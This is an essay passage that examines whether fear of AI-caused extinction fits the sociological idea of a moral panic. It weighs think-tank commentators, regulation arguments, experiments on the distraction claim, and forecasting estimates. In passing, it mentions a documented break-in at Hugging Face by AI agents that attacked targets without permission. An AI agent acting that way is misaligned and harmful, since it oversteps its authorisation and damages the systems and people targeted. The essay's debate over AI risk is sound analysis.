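Hier (2002) observed that "moral panic" had entered everyday speech and the news media, while sociologists disagreed about whether it was useful for analysis. Garland thinks the standard five criteria leave out an important feature, that people in a moral panic treat the bad behaviour as a symptom of a deeper problem in society. Writers who use the label often treat the alarm itself as a symptom to diagnose.

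### Explaining a belief before checking it

James Lewis's CSIS commentary on rumours of doom is a clear example. Lewis, a senior vice president at the think tank, writes that the question about warnings of extinction is "not whether they are right, since they are not", but why people make them. He suggests that nuclear war left a template that films have copied since 1945. He also thinks Americans lost faith in their ability to manage change after the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis and several failed wars. He thinks companies and commentators have learned that frightening stories win audiences.

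Some of this is plausible, but all of it could be true even if AI were dangerous. Someone who learned to fear machines from a film may still be right about a particular machine. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis invented a character, Ezekiel Bulver, who realises as a small boy that he never has to refute his opponents, because he can assume they are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

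James Lewis gives weak reasons for thinking the warnings false. He lists catastrophes that never came. He also argues that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe, but most warnings about extinction concern systems that nobody has built yet. Finally, he says Keynes noted in 1930 that fears of automation had proved wrong every time. Keynes actually called technological unemployment a new disease that people would hear a great deal about, though he thought it would pass.

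Motives do matter when we have to take someone's word. If a chemist says the tap water is safe and nobody else can test it, we should ask who pays her. If other chemists get the same result using her published method, who pays her hardly matters. Similarly, an AI company's interests are relevant when it reports on tests that only its own staff can run. Motives are much less relevant to Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, because anyone can examine the steps.

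### Writers who want less regulation

Grady and Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, write that many alarmists exaggerate because alarm attracts funding for their advocacy. A critic could make a similar charge against the Center, whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies.

A bigger problem is that Grady and Castro's cycle of panic has no stage at which a warning turns out to be right, so the warnings about leaded petrol would not fit anywhere in it. By placing generative AI in the cycle, they assumed that the fear of it was exaggerated.

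Grady and Castro are more convincing when they check a particular claim. They report that Access Now, a digital rights group, said Microsoft had trained VALL-E, a program that imitates voices, by secretly listening to calls on its Teams software. They reply that Microsoft used a public collection of recordings. If they are right, this refutes the complaint without any theory of panics.

They also separate two complaints by the American bandleader John Philip Sousa, who attacked recorded music in the early 1900s. They think he was wrong that recordings would ruin singing, but accept that he had a legitimate grievance about companies copying composers' work. In 1909, Congress gave composers a right to payment for recordings. Anyone who dismissed Sousa's whole essay as panic would have missed the complaint that lawmakers could act on.

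#### Dickinson's case against special laws

Dickinson makes a stronger argument for restraint, which is that legislators should seldom write special laws for new technologies because the general law of fraud, negligence and property usually covers the harm already. For example, defamation law already gave courts a way to deal with ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery.

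He adds that lawmakers can't know how a technology will develop or what risks different people would accept, and that large companies help write the rules. In his account, technology companies weakened California's 2018 privacy law by lobbying, and the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious. The public blames the Food and Drug Administration if it approves a harmful drug, but nobody can name the patients who died because it delayed a good one.

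His best example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hackers from breaking into sensitive computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. The Act also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and once computers were common in offices, prosecutors and employers could argue that this covered employees who broke company rules by checking personal email. Federal courts disagreed about the phrase for years. In 2021 the Supreme Court considered the case of a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for a private purpose. It ruled six to three that people break this part of the law only if they obtain information they had no right to see. The majority noted that the government's reading could make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

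The Act did age badly, but the fear behind it was not a panic. Hacking is a far bigger problem now than it was in 1986. Britain's experience also suggests that general law was not enough. Two men got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox in the 1980s, and prosecutors charged them with forgery because no law dealt with hacking. The House of Lords ruled in 1988 that this was not forgery, and Parliament passed a computer misuse law two years later. The American Act went wrong mainly because its wording was vague, and the courts, which Dickinson trusts to adapt the law, took decades to settle what it meant.

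Dickinson also wants to allow new technologies until they demonstrably cause harm. That is reasonable when the victim can sue afterwards, as someone defamed by a chatbot can. It doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

His points about ignorance and lobbying don't depend on whether people are exaggerating, since legislators can write a bad law about a real danger. But when he calls the history of technology regulation a history of moral panics, he also has to show that the fears were excessive. His evidence for that is uneven, as the early laws on lifts show.

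### Critics of the AI industry

People who want tougher rules for AI companies use the label too. Luccioni and LaCroix, who blame company executives for much of the panic, argue that talk of extinction pushes aside questions about energy, water, working conditions and who owns the data. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* similarly called for an end to talk of a future "AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

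Talk of extinction could distract people and still be true, just as a real kitchen fire would distract people from a leaking roof. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms also needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. In one version, the talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry more about extinction.

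#### Testing the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed only in subject. Participants then rated various risks. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses.

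The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. In the first study, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms also rose in that study, by 0.18 points, whereas they should have fallen if extinction talk crowded out other worries.

In the second study, by contrast, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. They repeated the measurement in a third study with 4,800 new participants and found no drop. People in every group of that study thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

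This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, so Luccioni and LaCroix could still be right about those.

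Extinction talk may also move the public less than its critics suppose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They write that extinction talk has not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### "Denial" and "paid to doubt"

Hoes announced her results on social media with the phrase "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post by a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, called the phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepted the finding. The writer reasoned that any bias Hoes had was against the result she reported. It is fair to consider her motive here, because it affects how far to trust her.

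People who fear AI don't always take such care. In his 2021 paper *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looked for their causes, and suggested ways to reduce them among AI researchers. Like James Lewis, he was trying to explain why people held a view he thought was wrong. Such an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows that the view is wrong.

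Some go further and call the sceptics deniers. The word suggests that the evidence is settled, as it is on climate change, where scientists have long temperature records and well-understood physics. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction, and LeCun and Ng have considered the arguments and rejected them. The word would be fairer in narrower cases, such as for someone who still insisted, after the documented break-in at Hugging Face, that AI agents never attack targets without permission.

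The charge that sceptics are paid to doubt comes from the history of tobacco. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". The charge was fair in that case because researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and company documents later showed what executives had known.

LeCun was an obvious target for the same charge while he worked at Meta, but he has kept his opinion since leaving. His new company uses a different approach from language models, which gives him an interest in calling them a dead end but no obvious interest in saying that AI is safe. The researcher Seth Baum warned in 2018 that companies could use scepticism about superintelligent AI as the tobacco industry had used doubt about the harms of smoking, but he judged that most of the scepticism so far was honest.

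### When the label is fair

People who call a fear a panic need an estimate of the harm from someone other than the campaigners or those trying to calm them. They also need a measure of how worried people are, which a selection of the most extreme headlines can't provide. They must then show a large gap between the two.

Even with both figures, we still have to decide how much worry a given danger deserves, a problem Waddington raised in *Mugging as a moral panic* (1986). We can partly avoid this by comparing two fears held by the same people.

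The American alarm over missing children meets all three conditions. It was about crime, not technology, but the evidence is unusually complete. Campaigners in the 1980s claimed that strangers abducted as many as 50,000 children a year. A 1990 study for the Justice Department estimated that strangers committed 200 to 300 serious kidnappings in 1988, and that such abductions ended in at most about 150 murders a year. Around the same time, a Mayo Clinic survey found that nearly three-quarters of parents feared abduction. Parents worried about it more than about car accidents, which killed thousands of children a year.

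It is fair to call parents' alarm about child murder exaggerated, although some children were murdered and a parent may reasonably dread a murder more than a crash. The danger from cars was many times greater, yet parents worried about it less.

The fear that AI will cause extinction doesn't yet meet the conditions for being called a panic. We have a rough measure of the alarm, since a third of Americans see a high risk, but no reliable estimate of the danger. The closest thing to an independent estimate comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

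If the chance of extinction from AI is 0.38 percent, calling the risk high may be an exaggeration, though some people would call any chance above one in a thousand high. If it is closer to the 10 percent that AI researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey, which also counted permanent disempowerment, the worried third are not exaggerating. A sceptic who calls their fear a panic therefore has to defend the lower figure. That is harder than it was in 2022, because the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025.
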